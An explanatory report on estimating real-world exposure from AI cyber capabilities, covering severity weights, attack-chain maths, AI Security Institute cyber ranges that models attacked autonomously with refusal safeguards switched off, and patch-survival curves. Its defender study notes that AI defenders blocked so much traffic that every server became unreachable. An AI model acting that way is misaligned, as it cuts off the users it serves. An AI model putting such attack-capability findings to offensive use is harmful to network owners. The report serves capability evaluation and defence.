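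The mix also changes quickly. Network edge devices were the most common targets on VulnCheck's list in 2025. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that content management systems, the software behind many websites, made up a third of new entries in the first half of 2026, a larger share than in the past. For the invented model, moving ten points of population share from appliances to web applications would raise the estimate from 48% to 52%.

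Some of the change may reflect who monitors for exploitation. Garrity links a jump in exploited CVEs from 2024 onwards to security firms that began assigning CVE numbers to WordPress plugin flaws in large numbers. One of those firms, Patchstack, was the first to report exploitation of 70 of the 495 flaws that VulnCheck added in early 2026. There may be no comparable industry looking for exploited flaws in cheap cameras.

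A list of flaws also counts each flaw once, however widely attackers use it. Cyentia's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild*, a study of 237,687 CVEs, found that half of the exploited CVEs never appeared in more than 0.02% of organisations, and fewer than 5% reached more than 10% of organisations. Shares taken from a KEV list therefore reflect the variety of flaws attackers use, and may be a poor guide to the mix of attacks.

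### What can serve as a severity weight

Group shares count every flaw in a group equally. To give some flaws more influence, an analyst can multiply each group's share by the group's average severity weight and rescale the results to total 100%. Possible severity weights measure quite different things.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates technical severity from 0 to 10. In version 3.1, the base score adds an exploitability part to an impact part. The exploitability part is 8.22 multiplied by four numbers, which reflect whether the attacker can work over a network, how complicated the attack is, what access it needs beforehand, and whether a user has to do something. The impact part depends on the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability. A flaw with the worst value on every count gets 3.89 + 5.87, which the standard rounds up to 9.8. (Flaws whose damage spreads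 beyond the vulnerable component can score higher.)

This coarse scale produces many ties. Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026), in *Ties at the Top*, examined 15,141 CVEs from the first quarter of 2026 and found 1,434 with a score of exactly 9.8. CVSS also makes a weak multiplier, because it isn't designed so that a flaw scoring 9.8 is twice as harmful as one scoring 4.9, and the score doesn't measure whether anyone will attack.

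Every day, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) gives each CVE a probability that security sensors will observe exploitation within the next 30 days. Its inputs include the vendor, the flaw's age, online mentions and published exploit code (Koscinski et al., 2025, *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*). EPSS does not estimate damage, and it counts attempts whether or not they succeed. *FORGE* (2026) notes that it also treats the existence of exploit code as evidence without checking that the code works.

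Since exposure estimates usually cover a year, the monthly probability p needs converting. Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026), in *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, use

1 − (1 − p)^(365/30)

which turns a 5% monthly chance into 46% over a year. They call the assumption behind it naive, because it holds the score constant while real scores rise and fall.

A simpler method gives a flaw a weight of 1 if it is listed in KEV and 0 if it is not. Listings are based on confirmed exploitation instead of a forecast, but a flaw weighted 0 may have been exploited without anyone noticing.

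*Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a metric published by the US standards agency NIST, fills part of that gap. Mell and Spring (2025) combine a flaw's past EPSS scores into the probability that someone has already observed its exploitation:

LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂)…(1 − eₜ)

where each e is the EPSS score at the start of a successive 30-day window, scaled down if the last window is shorter. One WordPress plugin flaw never had an EPSS score above 0.16, but its scores over 20 windows combine to a probability of 0.70. The result is a lower bound because EPSS deliberately ignores past exploitation, which makes further exploitation more likely. That reasoning depends on EPSS being well calibrated, however. If its scores are slightly too high, multiplying many of them together compounds the error. Mell and Spring say that the metric's margin of error is unknown, because the data needed to test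 it are not public.

Bug bounties, the sums that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, depend on the software maker's budget as well as on how dangerous the flaw is. An abandoned router has no bounty but may still be under constant attack.

Money at stake is the most direct weight for financial harm, but also the noisiest. In the smart-contract study by Xiao and colleagues, two thefts accounted for 92% of the value of the 19 recent contracts that the models exploited. Statisticians measure the effect of uneven weights with an effective sample size, (Σv)² / Σv², where v is each item's weight. For those 19 contracts, it is at most about 2.4. A value-weighted success rate would therefore depend almost entirely on whether a model solved those two tasks.

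The chosen weight has to fit the rest of the calculation. Multiplying shares from a KEV list by EPSS scores counts attackers' preferences twice. A money-weighted success rate is the share of the value at stake that a model could take, so the analyst should multiply it by the average stake per target, not by the average loss per successful attack, because the successes are already a selected group.

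### How accurate EPSS is

Version 5 of EPSS came out on 15 June 2026. *EPSS V5 Is Here*, from Empirical Security, which helps build EPSS, reports that version 5 scored 0.633, against 0.514 for version 4 on the same data. Random guessing would score about 0.025 and perfect ranking would score 1.

Martinuz and Ceravolo independently tested EPSS version 4 on 38,368 CVEs published between mid-March and December 2025. They ranked the CVEs by EPSS and by CVSS, using the scores available 30 days after publication, and selected the top 5% of each ranking. They checked which flaws CISA added to its KEV catalogue in the following 180 days. The EPSS selection included 16 of the 40 later additions and the CVSS selection included 5, while a random 5% would include about two. For flaws from the first quarter of 2026, the EPSS selection included 3 of 11 and the CVSS selection 4, though the CVSS figure could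 have been anywhere from 1 to 5 depending on how ties were broken.

The test is harder than it looks because it leaves out flaws that CISA had already listed by the thirtieth day. In the 2025 group, this excluded 92 flaws and left 40. EPSS also has trouble with flaws that attackers exploit early. In the study by Koscinski and colleagues, more than 22% of the flaws that later entered the KEV catalogue had no EPSS score before they were exploited, and only 19.9% ever scored above 0.5.

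A low score can be correct even if attackers later exploit the flaw. If a thousand flaws each have a 1% chance of being exploited, about ten will be, and no forecaster could say which. Patching teams need a good ranking, but reweighting depends mainly on getting the average probability in each group right. Empirical Security says it has improved this calibration in version 5, but all the accuracy figures above measure ranking or selection. An analyst who wants to use EPSS as a weight should compare the sum of the forecast probabilities in each group with the number of flaws in it that attackers later exploited.

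### How many flaws attackers ever use

Published figures for the share of CVEs that attackers exploit run from 0.5% to 14.6%, mainly because they count different things. CISA's catalogue held about 0.5% of all CVEs in December 2024. VulnCheck found that attackers exploited 422 of the more than 40,000 CVEs published in 2025, or about 1%, within the year (CyberScoop, *Vulnerabilities grew like weeds in 2025, but only 1% were weaponized*). Cyentia counted any observed exploitation activity at any time and got about 6%.

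The widest range comes from NIST's metric. Mell and Spring calculated that the expected share of CVEs exploited as of January 2025 was 1.5% for those published since March 2023 and 14.6% for all CVEs. Older flaws have had more time to be exploited, but the older EPSS scores are less accurate.

VulnCheck counted 495 flaws with first evidence of exploitation in the first half of 2026. Dividing that count by the number of CVEs published in the same months gives its widely quoted figure of 1.4%, down from a peak of 2.7% in late 2023. Many of the 495 were published earlier, so the figure isn't the chance that attackers will exploit a new flaw.

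The fall in the share of new CVEs that are exploited doesn't mean that attackers are less active. The number of newly exploited flaws rose by 10% from the previous half-year, while the number of new CVEs rose by 45%. The growth in CVEs has since accelerated. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 3,009 new CVEs in November 2025 and 17,223 in November 2026. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to people searching for flaws with AI, according to KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026). Zero Day Clock, a public tracker, doesn't calculate this share because part of the growth in CVEs comes from more organisations being allowed to issue CVE numbers.

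Applying the 2.7% rate from late 2023 to the roughly 100,000 CVEs published in 2026 by mid-November would predict 2,700 exploited flaws, while applying 1.4% would predict 1,400. Forecasting the number of exploited flaws directly from past counts avoids using a denominator that can grow fivefold in a year.

KEV listing is also limited as a weight because few CVEs are listed. At a rate of 1.4%, a random sample of 898 CVEs, the number of flaws in ExploitGym, would contain about 13 with known exploitation, and the other 885 would get a weight of zero.

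### A ranking that flips

The choice of weight can decide which of two models looks more dangerous. Suppose Model A is the model from the invented example, and Model B solves 60% of the web tasks, 60% of the browser and kernel tasks and 40% of the appliance tasks. Suppose also that, in the population, these three groups have average EPSS scores of 10%, 3% and 10%, and average bounties of $5,000, $100,000 and $20,000.

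| Weighting | Web / browser and kernel / appliance | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's own mix | 75 / 12.5 / 12.5 | 67.5% | 57.5% |
| Population shares | 30 / 20 / 50 | 48% | 50% |
| Shares × EPSS | 35 / 7 / 58 | 53% | 48% |
| Shares × bounty | 5 / 63 / 32 | 29% | 54% |

The models do equally well on appliances, so Model B leads whenever browser and kernel flaws carry more than half the weight of web flaws. The EPSS row suits a hospital worried about the attacks it will face next month. The bounty row is closer to what a well-funded intelligence service might gain, since it cares more about rare and valuable exploits than common ones.

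Model B's 25-point lead in the last row is also fragile. It comes from just five browser and kernel tasks, of which Model B solved three and Model A solved one. Analysts should choose the weights before they see the scores, because so many weightings are defensible that they could easily find one that favours either model.

### When attackers' habits change

EPSS, KEV lists and shares taken from past attacks all reflect what people found worth exploiting when skilled human labour was the main cost. If criminals rarely attacked browsers because a working exploit took a specialist months, browser flaws get a low weight. A model that writes such exploits cheaply then gains little in the score, even though cheap exploits could lead criminals to start attacking browsers. Hellsten and colleagues give the related example of devices in electricity substations, which have very low EPSS scores because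 attacks on them are hard to turn into money. Those scores are little use for estimating what a hostile state would do.

The evidence that attackers' habits have already changed is mixed. Attackers exploited about 200 CVEs within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, almost the same as in 2024 and 2025, and flaws found with AI were no more likely than others to be attacked. However, *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (Woollacott, 2026) cites a Google finding that exploitation had grown by almost 100%. EPSS's lead disappeared in early 2026, but eleven KEV additions are far too few to show that version 4, released a year earlier, had become outdated.

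One option is to retrain the weights often on recent attacks. This helps if attackers' habits change slowly, but the weights will always lag behind a sudden change. Another is to use weights that don't depend on attackers' past choices, such as the number of installed systems or the money at stake. These weights describe what attackers could target, so they suit an estimate of potential harm better than a forecast for the next few months. A more ambitious option is to model attackers' choices directly, by comparing what each kind of attack would earn with what it would cost once AI does part of the work.

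The simplest response is to vary the weights and report the range of estimates. If each group's share in the invented example could be anything from half to double its historical value, Model A's estimate would range from 38% to 62% and Model B's from 45% to 55%, before accounting for sampling error. Model B's range is narrower because its success rates are more even across groups, so its estimate depends less on what attackers do next.

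## From a solved task to a completed attack

A reweighted success rate estimates how often a model can exploit a flaw from the target population. Exploiting a flaw in a smart contract is nearly the whole attack, because the exploit takes the money. On a company network, an exploit usually gives the attacker control of one computer, which may hold nothing worth stealing. The attacker still has to gain wider permissions, find the valuable machines, move to them and take or damage something before anyone intervenes. The full sequence, from getting in to doing harm, is called an attack chain.

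Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+*, which describes a method of scoring cyber operations, calls a single focused problem an atomic task and notes that a full operation can take an expert weeks or months. A model that can solve atomic tasks can't necessarily carry out a full operation. According to Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, models commonly do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to put them in sequence, choose between branches or correct their own errors.

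### Naming the steps

Security specialists usually name the steps with ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour maintained by MITRE, an American non-profit. ATT&CK groups behaviour into tactics, which are the attacker's goals. They include initial access (getting in), privilege escalation (gaining wider permissions), lateral movement (reaching other machines), exfiltration (getting data out) and impact (destroying data or stopping systems). Attackers skip some tactics and repeat others rather than following a fixed sequence, so an analyst has to decide which ones a particular attack needs.

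Defenders use the same names, so defence can also be measured step by step. Security Today (2026) reports that the security vendor Simbian tested eleven language models on finding traces of attacks in realistic logs. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, found an average of 46% of the evidence per tactic, and 63% on the tactic where it did best.

Most benchmarks cover only a few tactics. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) proposes examining the whole attack chain, partly to find the steps that nobody has tested. Leaving one of these steps out of an exposure estimate is the same as assuming that attackers always succeed at it.

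### Multiplying the steps

The chance of completing a chain is

P(attack) = P(step 1) × P(step 2 | step 1) × … × P(step n | all earlier steps)

where the vertical bar means "given". The rule is exact, but it needs the chance of each step in runs that have already got that far. Benchmarks usually supply something else, the success rate on each step tested separately. Multiplying those separate rates is correct only if the steps are independent.

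If an attack takes ten independent steps and a model succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the whole attack 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). At 80% per step, it completes the attack 11% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. A fairly small improvement in per-step reliability can therefore turn a model that rarely finishes a long attack into one that usually does.

If the steps of a ten-step attack are not independent and each step succeeds in 90% of attempts, the whole attack could succeed anywhere from 0% to 90% of the time, depending on whether the failures fall in the same attempts or in different ones. The table compares some invented ten-step attacks.

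| Assumption | Chance of completing the attack |
|---|---|
| Every step independent at 90% | 35% |
| 80% of networks are weak (99% per step) and 20% are strong (54% per step) | 72% |
| Two independent tries at every step, 90% per try | 90% |
| Three independent routes, each with ten steps at 90% | 72% |
| Nine steps at 99% and one at 10% | 9% |

In the second row, the average success rate per step is still 90%, but failures mostly happen on strong networks. The attacker completes most attacks on weak networks and almost none on strong ones. A model's skill can have the same effect, because what makes it good at one step often makes it good at the next.

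The gains from retries and alternative routes are easy to overstate. Retries help only if a failure goes unnoticed, and routes that look separate often pass through the same guarded machine. However, a failed attack may make the network easier for the next attacker to attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes tests in which one model saved time and money by using progress that another model had already made on the same target.

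An attack with several required steps can't be more likely to succeed than its hardest step, and for current models that step may be avoiding detection. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on network attack tasks and on finding and exploiting flaws, but only 52% on evasion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94%, 85% and 51% on the same three kinds of task. If an attack needed one success of each kind, and the three were independent, Sol would complete 41% of attacks and Astra 52%, a gain of only 11 points because evasion barely improved.

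### Simulated company networks

A cyber range is a simulated network of computers that a model has to attack from start to finish. The completion rate measures how often the model succeeds at every step, so it accounts for any dependence between steps, and nobody has to multiply separate scores. Models did poorly in early tests. *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) tested Llama 3, GPT-4 Turbo and other models as autonomous attackers, and found that they could survey a network but mostly failed to reach the later stages of an attack.

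The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a cyber range called The Last Ones. Its simulated attack has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's model became the first to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The model also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks.

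Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in three of ten attempts, which corresponds to a typical success rate of about 96% per step. It completed an average of 22 steps, or 69%, but this is not the success rate per step, because a run that stops at step 18 never tries the other fourteen. If each step independently had a 69% chance of success, the model would complete all 32 about once in 160,000 attempts. The seven failed attempts must have averaged nearly 18 steps, so the model generally got well into the network before it stalled.

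AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives results for a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts. It also completed Cooling Tower, a range with industrial control equipment that the earlier version had failed to complete, in three of ten. The apparent doubling on The Last Ones, from three successes in ten to six, could be due to chance, since the exact 95% intervals are 7–65% and 26–88%. The gap between single tasks and chains is clearer, because Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's longest single tasks every time, with a fortieth of the budget it had on the ranges.

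Both ranges were easy targets in some respects. The model started with access to a network that nobody was defending, and setting off alerts carried no penalty. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access.

AISI's next major test was much harder. AISI and the security firm SpecterOps spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated network of a company doing sensitive research, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The network had separate corporate, management and research sections, encrypted or signed internal traffic, and automated protection on its computers. The model's goal was to gain administrative control of the research section. Unlike in the earlier ranges, the builders did not deliberately include an attack route.

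On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reported that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run.

| Range | Model | Runs completed successfully | Median time and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 6 of 10 | Not given |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Not given |
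| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview (newer version) | 3 of 10 | Not given |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours, $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours, $168 |

An unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra's best run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Headlines used the best run, but the median run is the better input for an estimate. The computing cost of either run would do little to limit how many attacks people attempt.

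*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes several conditions that favoured the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that normally make the models refuse such work. No person or AI system was responding to alerts. Some of Windows' built-in protections were off because they didn't run well on the simulated machines, and the software lacked updates from September onwards. A mistake in the network's set-up also let the models reach internal systems directly, when they should have had to break into outer machines first. The models had no passwords, but AISI treats their starting position as equivalent to an existing foothold. It plans to test entry from outside and attacks from a foothold separately in the next version.

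The setup error weakens the result as evidence about the models' ability to break in, but much less as evidence about what they can do once inside, since they still had to defeat a network that experts had tried to secure. AISI says the models did original research to do so, which it hadn't seen in its earlier ranges, and it considers the result support for OpenAI's Critical rating of both models.

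Irregular, by contrast, found that GPT-6 Astra could not successfully attack fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible, because "hardened" has no standard definition and Irregular's targets may have been better defended or offered no comparable head start. An analyst therefore shouldn't apply Zero Energy's completion rate to every network whose owner calls it hardened.

### Tests with someone defending

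Two kinds of evidence from 2026 show how much a defender's response can change the outcome of an attack. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), AI agents defended simulated networks while another agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, attacked them for an hour. Without a defender, the attacker captured all six flags on a six-machine network and 20 of 30 on a larger one.

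Defending only one machine made little difference. On the small network, the attacker went through an undefended server and still captured four flags. On the large network, it captured 18 to 21, depending on which machine was defended. When defenders covered every machine, the attacker captured no flags on either network. A single defending agent with access to the whole network also kept the attacker from capturing any, at a cost of $1.31 to $6.41.

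Those complete defences are only limited reassurance. On the larger network, the defenders blocked connections so thoroughly that every server became unreachable. A real company that did this would probably lock out its customers and staff. The defenders also started with administrative access and full knowledge of the network, and the attacker was several generations behind GPT-6.2 Astra. Most of the researchers work for a company that makes one of the two defending models.

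Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also used two more elaborate commercial ranges, where the defender had a 30-minute head start. In a military intelligence scenario, the defender reduced the number of compromised machines from all 16 to none. On a company network, a defender running Opus 4.6 cut the number of compromised machines by 45% and slowed the attacker by a factor of three. The smaller defending model spotted the attacker ten times faster than Opus but didn't follow up with steps such as changing stolen passwords. It lost 11 of 13 machines, the same as with no defender, so detection alone isn't a reliable measure of whether a defender can stop an attack.

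The other evidence comes from people attacking real organisations. CISA's red team, specialists who simulate intruders with the owner's permission, attacked a government services body and a water company at the same time. Starks (2026) reports in *Water sector passes, government sector fails* that the team got into both, but that only the water company quickly shut the intrusions down. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), the water company's staff took affected machines offline in 10, 2 and 20 minutes, while nobody at the government body responded.

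IntelFusions adds that the team eventually took control of the Windows network at both organisations. Red teams often continue after defenders catch them, to test the rest of the network. A takeover in an exercise therefore doesn't prove that a criminal would have got as far. Even so, the exercise is a reason not to assume that one fast response ends an attack.

### Discounting a range result

Response time gives an analyst one way to adjust a range score. If defenders catch and remove intruders at a constant rate of h per hour, the chance that an attack lasting T hours escapes is

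e^(−hT)

Suppose that h is 0.05, or roughly a 5% chance each hour that someone stops the attack. An attack that takes 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median on Zero Energy, would finish before being stopped 46% of the time. One that takes 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would do so only 12% of the time. Both models have a perfect completion rate, but the faster one is almost four times as likely to finish before anyone stops it. The calculation assumes that speed doesn't make an attack more conspicuous. AISI's ranges can't show whether that's true, because alerts had no consequences.

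Organisations remove intruders at such different rates that the analyst should average the escape probabilities, not the removal rates. Suppose half of all targets remove intruders at a rate of three per hour and the other half never notice them. Attacks lasting 15.4 hours would then escape about 50% of the time. Putting the average rate, 1.5 per hour, into the formula gives a probability of almost zero.

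The estimate needs a separate adjustment for differences between networks. Zero Energy was small and had no cloud services, real users or forgotten old equipment. These differences could bias the result in either direction, because a larger network offers more ways in but also takes longer to search. GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes give an exact 95% interval of 74% to 100%. That interval describes repeated runs on one network, so the sample size for an estimate about networks in general is closer to one than to twelve.

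An invented estimate for one type of target might look like this:

| Factor | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker gains a foothold | 5% | 20% | 50% |
| The model completes the range from there | 74% | 95% | 100% |
| The result carries over to the target's network | 30% | 60% | 90% |
| Nobody stops the attack in time | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Control of the network leads to a real loss | 60% | 80% | 100% |
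| **Product** | **0.1%** | **4.6%** | **41%** |

The extremes exaggerate the uncertainty, since all five factors are unlikely to be at their lowest or highest together. The completion rate, the only factor measured directly, varies by a factor of about 1.4, while the chance of a foothold varies tenfold, so more runs on Zero Energy would hardly narrow the estimate. A test on twelve different networks would help more, as would one with responders who can end the attempt after a single mistake. Until such tests exist, analysts mostly have to ask specialists for the missing probabilities.

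Some corrections raise the estimate. AISI calls its result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better software around the model, a larger budget or a human guide could improve performance. It also didn't measure how much the models would help a skilled attacker. Many real networks are weaker than Zero Energy, so the carry-over factor for a poorly run network may be close to 100%.

The foothold factor also has to match the list of targets. If the list covers all organisations, the factor should include the chance that a target has an exploitable system within the attacker's reach. If the list is already limited to such systems, including that chance would discount the estimate twice.

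## Counting the systems that can be reached and are unpatched

To get a foothold through a software flaw, an attacker needs to reach a system that has the flaw and hasn't been patched. For each flaw, an analyst therefore needs to know how many vulnerable systems attackers can reach on the day the flaw becomes public, and what share of them remain unpatched in each week after that.

### Scanning the whole internet

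IPv4, the older internet addressing system, allows about 4.3 billion addresses, few enough for a scanner to try every one. The companies Censys and Shodan do this continuously and sell access to searchable records of the replies. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit, runs similar scans every day and sends network owners free reports about their vulnerable machines.

A system's reply rarely reveals directly whether it has a particular flaw, so analysts infer this from a fingerprint, a set of details that identify the product and its version, such as a version number in the greeting or the wording of a login page. They then check whether the CVE entry lists that version as affected. A more reliable method is to send a harmless request that patched and unpatched systems answer differently, but someone has to write a test for each flaw, and some flaws have no safe test.

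A scan can count systems that aren't vulnerable. Some are honeypots, which are decoys that researchers run to attract attackers by imitating vulnerable systems. Others are servers that have already been repaired. Linux distributors such as Debian and Red Hat often copy a security fix into an older version of a program, so a repaired server may still report the old version number. A scan can also miss systems that attackers can reach. Some owners block the well-known scanners but not other visitors, and IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, has far too many addresses to scan them all. A scan from outside also misses machines behind a firewall, which an attacker can reach after getting a foothold on the same network.

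An analyst can correct for both kinds of error:

vulnerable reachable systems = systems flagged × share of flags that are correct / share of vulnerable systems that the scan finds

Suppose a scan flags 50,000 systems, and a check of a random sample shows that 10% are decoys and another 10% are already patched. That leaves 40,000 real, unpatched systems. The analyst can estimate how many the scan missed by comparing it with a second scan. If the second scan finds 35,000 confirmed systems, including 28,000 of the 40,000, it seems to find 70% of all such systems, so the estimated total is 35,000 / 0.7 = 50,000. This matches the original count only because the first scan happened to miss as many systems as it wrongly flagged. The method assumes that each scan misses systems independently of the other, so the estimate is too low if many owners block both.

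Scans are little use for counting browsers, office programs and most phones, because these products don't respond to unsolicited connection requests. Analysts instead need the makers' figures for how many people use each version.

### The share still unpatched

Medical statisticians plot the share of patients still alive at each point after a diagnosis and call the result a survival curve. Security analysts can plot the share of vulnerable systems still unpatched in the same way. If S(t) is that share t days after the fix comes out, then

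exposure = reachable vulnerable systems × area under S(t) after an exploit exists

The unit of exposure is the system-day. Ten servers that stay unpatched for one day after an exploit exists contribute ten system-days, and so does one server that stays unpatched for ten days. The estimate needs an end date because some systems never get the fix and would otherwise add system-days forever.

Qualys' *The Broken Physics of Remediation* (2026) includes one of the largest datasets on such curves. Qualys, which sells software for finding unpatched machines, analysed more than a billion records from over 10,000 organisations. Each record covers one KEV flaw on one machine. In 2025, 85% of the affected machines were still unpatched when CISA added the flaw to its catalogue, 63% a week later, 33% after three weeks and 12% after 90 days. Joining these points with straight lines gives an area under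 the curve of about 27 days, so the average affected machine was unpatched for about 27 of the first 90 days. All of that time counts as exposure because CISA lists a flaw only after someone has exploited it. The estimate leaves out any exposure before the listing.

The curve may not match the systems in a scan. Qualys' customers pay to find their unpatched machines, so they probably patch faster than organisations that don't look. The records also include laptops and internal servers, which may be patched at a different rate from the internet-facing systems in the scan. An analyst can avoid both problems by repeating the scan every week and tracking the count. An analyst who has only a late scan should start the curve on the date of that scan. If 6,000 servers are still vulnerable on day 20, multiplying them by the share unpatched on day 20 would count the earlier patching twice.

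### Why Verizon's two figures don't combine

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations fully remediated 26% of KEV vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier, and that the median time to full resolution rose from 32 to 43 days. The data cover more than 13,000 organisations, and the median number of KEV vulnerabilities an organisation had to patch rose from 11 to 16, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*.

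The Qualys curve, extended to a year with 9–12% of machines still unpatched, gives 50 to 60 days of exposure per system in that year. Assuming that 26% of systems get the fix, with a median delay of 43 days, and that the other 74% never do would overstate the exposure, at about 285 days.

The 26% is the share of flaws that organisations fully fixed, not the share of machines they patched. Wiz, a cloud security company, reports from the same data that 16% of the flaws were not fixed at all, so organisations must have partly fixed the other 58%. A company that patches 950 of its 1,000 affected servers has protected 95% of them but has not fully fixed the flaw. If each affected machine has a 95% chance of getting the fix, independently of the others, an organisation with 26 affected machines has a 26% chance of patching all of them.

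Verizon most likely calculated the 43-day median time to full resolution from only the flaws that organisations finished fixing. In a simple count of all KEV flaws, at least half would have to be fully resolved to give a median, and only 26% were. The figure therefore describes the quicker cases, but it also measures the time until the last machine is patched, when most of the others may have had the fix for weeks.

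Verizon's survival curve is a separate analysis, which uses Qualys' records of flaws on individual machines. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) reports that 35% of these instances were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, compared with 27% a year earlier, and that about 9% had no near-term prospect of a fix. The median time from detecting a flaw on a machine to closing it was 9 days. On the survival curve, half of the machines have the fix about 12 days after the listing. The medians of 9, 12 and 43 days are compatible because they are measured from different events and count different things. The curve for individual machines is the right one for an exposure estimate.

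Even that curve averages over very different products. Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) groups KEV flaws by type of product and finds that, in nearly every group, more than half of the affected machines were unpatched. Development tools were worst, followed by the software that runs virtual machines. One likely reason these figures differ from the curve is that common programs which update themselves dominate its billion machine records, while Tenable averages rarer products separately. An estimate for virtual-machine servers therefore needs a curve based on those servers.

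Verizon's researchers suggest that organisations may be near a limit on how fast they can patch. In a passage quoted in runZero's *beyond bugs*, they write that organisations at their best fix 30–40% of KEV instances in the first week, and they compare this rate to the speed of light. It may be a limit for manual patching, but automatic patching can be faster. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits* that Microsoft's Windows Autopatch service typically offers an update to 90% of enrolled devices within seven days and forces a restart on day 11. A forecast for several years ahead should therefore allow the patching curve to change.

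### What an earlier exploit adds

Writing an exploit from a published fix used to take specialists weeks. In a 2020 analysis by the security company Mandiant, which Xiao and colleagues cite, 16 of 25 flaws took a month or more. Suppose AI cuts the delay between fix and exploit from 30 days to one.

The simplest patch curve assumes steady patching, in which half of the remaining systems get the fix in every interval of m days:

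S(t) = 2^(−t/m)

With m = 43, a slow but plausible patching rate, 98% of systems are unpatched on day 1 and 62% on day 30. The area under the curve from day T onwards is (m / ln 2) × S(T), or 62 days × S(T). An exploit that appears on day 30 therefore gives an average of 38 days of exposure per system, and one that appears on day 1 gives 61, about 1.6 times as much. For 10,000 reachable systems, the earlier exploit raises total exposure from roughly 380,000 system-days to 610,000.

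A group that never patches changes the result considerably. The table counts exposure per system up to the end of the first year.

| Patching pattern | Exploit on day 30 | Exploit on day 1 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone patches, 43-day median | 38 days | 61 days | 1.6 |
| 10% never patch, the rest have a 43-day median | 68 days | 91 days | 1.35 |
| 30% never patch, the rest have a 43-day median | 127 days | 152 days | 1.2 |
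| Everyone patches, 12-day median | 3 days | 16 days | 5.3 |
| 10% never patch, the rest have a 12-day median | 36 days | 51 days | 1.4 |

When everyone patches quickly, few targets remain for a slow attacker, so speed matters a lot. If even 10% never patch, they account for most of the exposure to a late exploit, and the ratio of early to late exposure falls from 5.3 to 1.4. The difference between the two changes much less. With the 43-day median, the earlier exploit adds about 23 days of exposure per system whether or not 10% never patch. Estimates of uplift in system-days should therefore use the difference, because the ratio can be small even when the increase is large.

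The ratio also depends on the end date. If the estimate stops after 90 days instead of a year, the ratio in the top row rises from 1.6 to almost 2, because the late exploit has less time to be used against systems that are patched slowly.

System-days are a good measure when attacks on each system are rare, because a system that is vulnerable for twice as long is then about twice as likely to be attacked. If attackers scan the whole internet and hit every vulnerable system within hours, the number of victims depends on how many systems are unpatched at that moment, not on how long they stay unpatched. In the bottom row of the table, 95% of systems are unpatched on day 1 and 26% on day 30, so the earlier exploit would produce 3.7 times as many victims instead of 1.4 times. When attackers move that fast, systems that are never patched reduce the advantage of speed far less.

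### What a mean time to exploit of minus seven days hides

The time to exploit is the time from a flaw's disclosure to its first use in an attack, and it's negative if the attack came first. Mandiant's latest estimate of the mean is minus seven days, according to Kutscher (2026) in *M-Trends 2026*. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* puts the 2018 mean at 63 days.

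A few flaws exploited long before disclosure can produce a mean of minus seven days even if attackers exploit most flaws after disclosure. If they exploit nine flaws five days after disclosure and a tenth 115 days before it, the mean is minus seven days and the median is plus five. Among 52 KEV flaws for which Qualys had full timelines, attackers exploited one in the Windows kernel 182 days before disclosure, which lowers the group's mean by 3.5 days. Very late cases can also raise a mean well above the median. In Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic*, the median time until CISA lists a flaw fell from 8.5 to 5 days, while the mean fell from 61 to 28.5.

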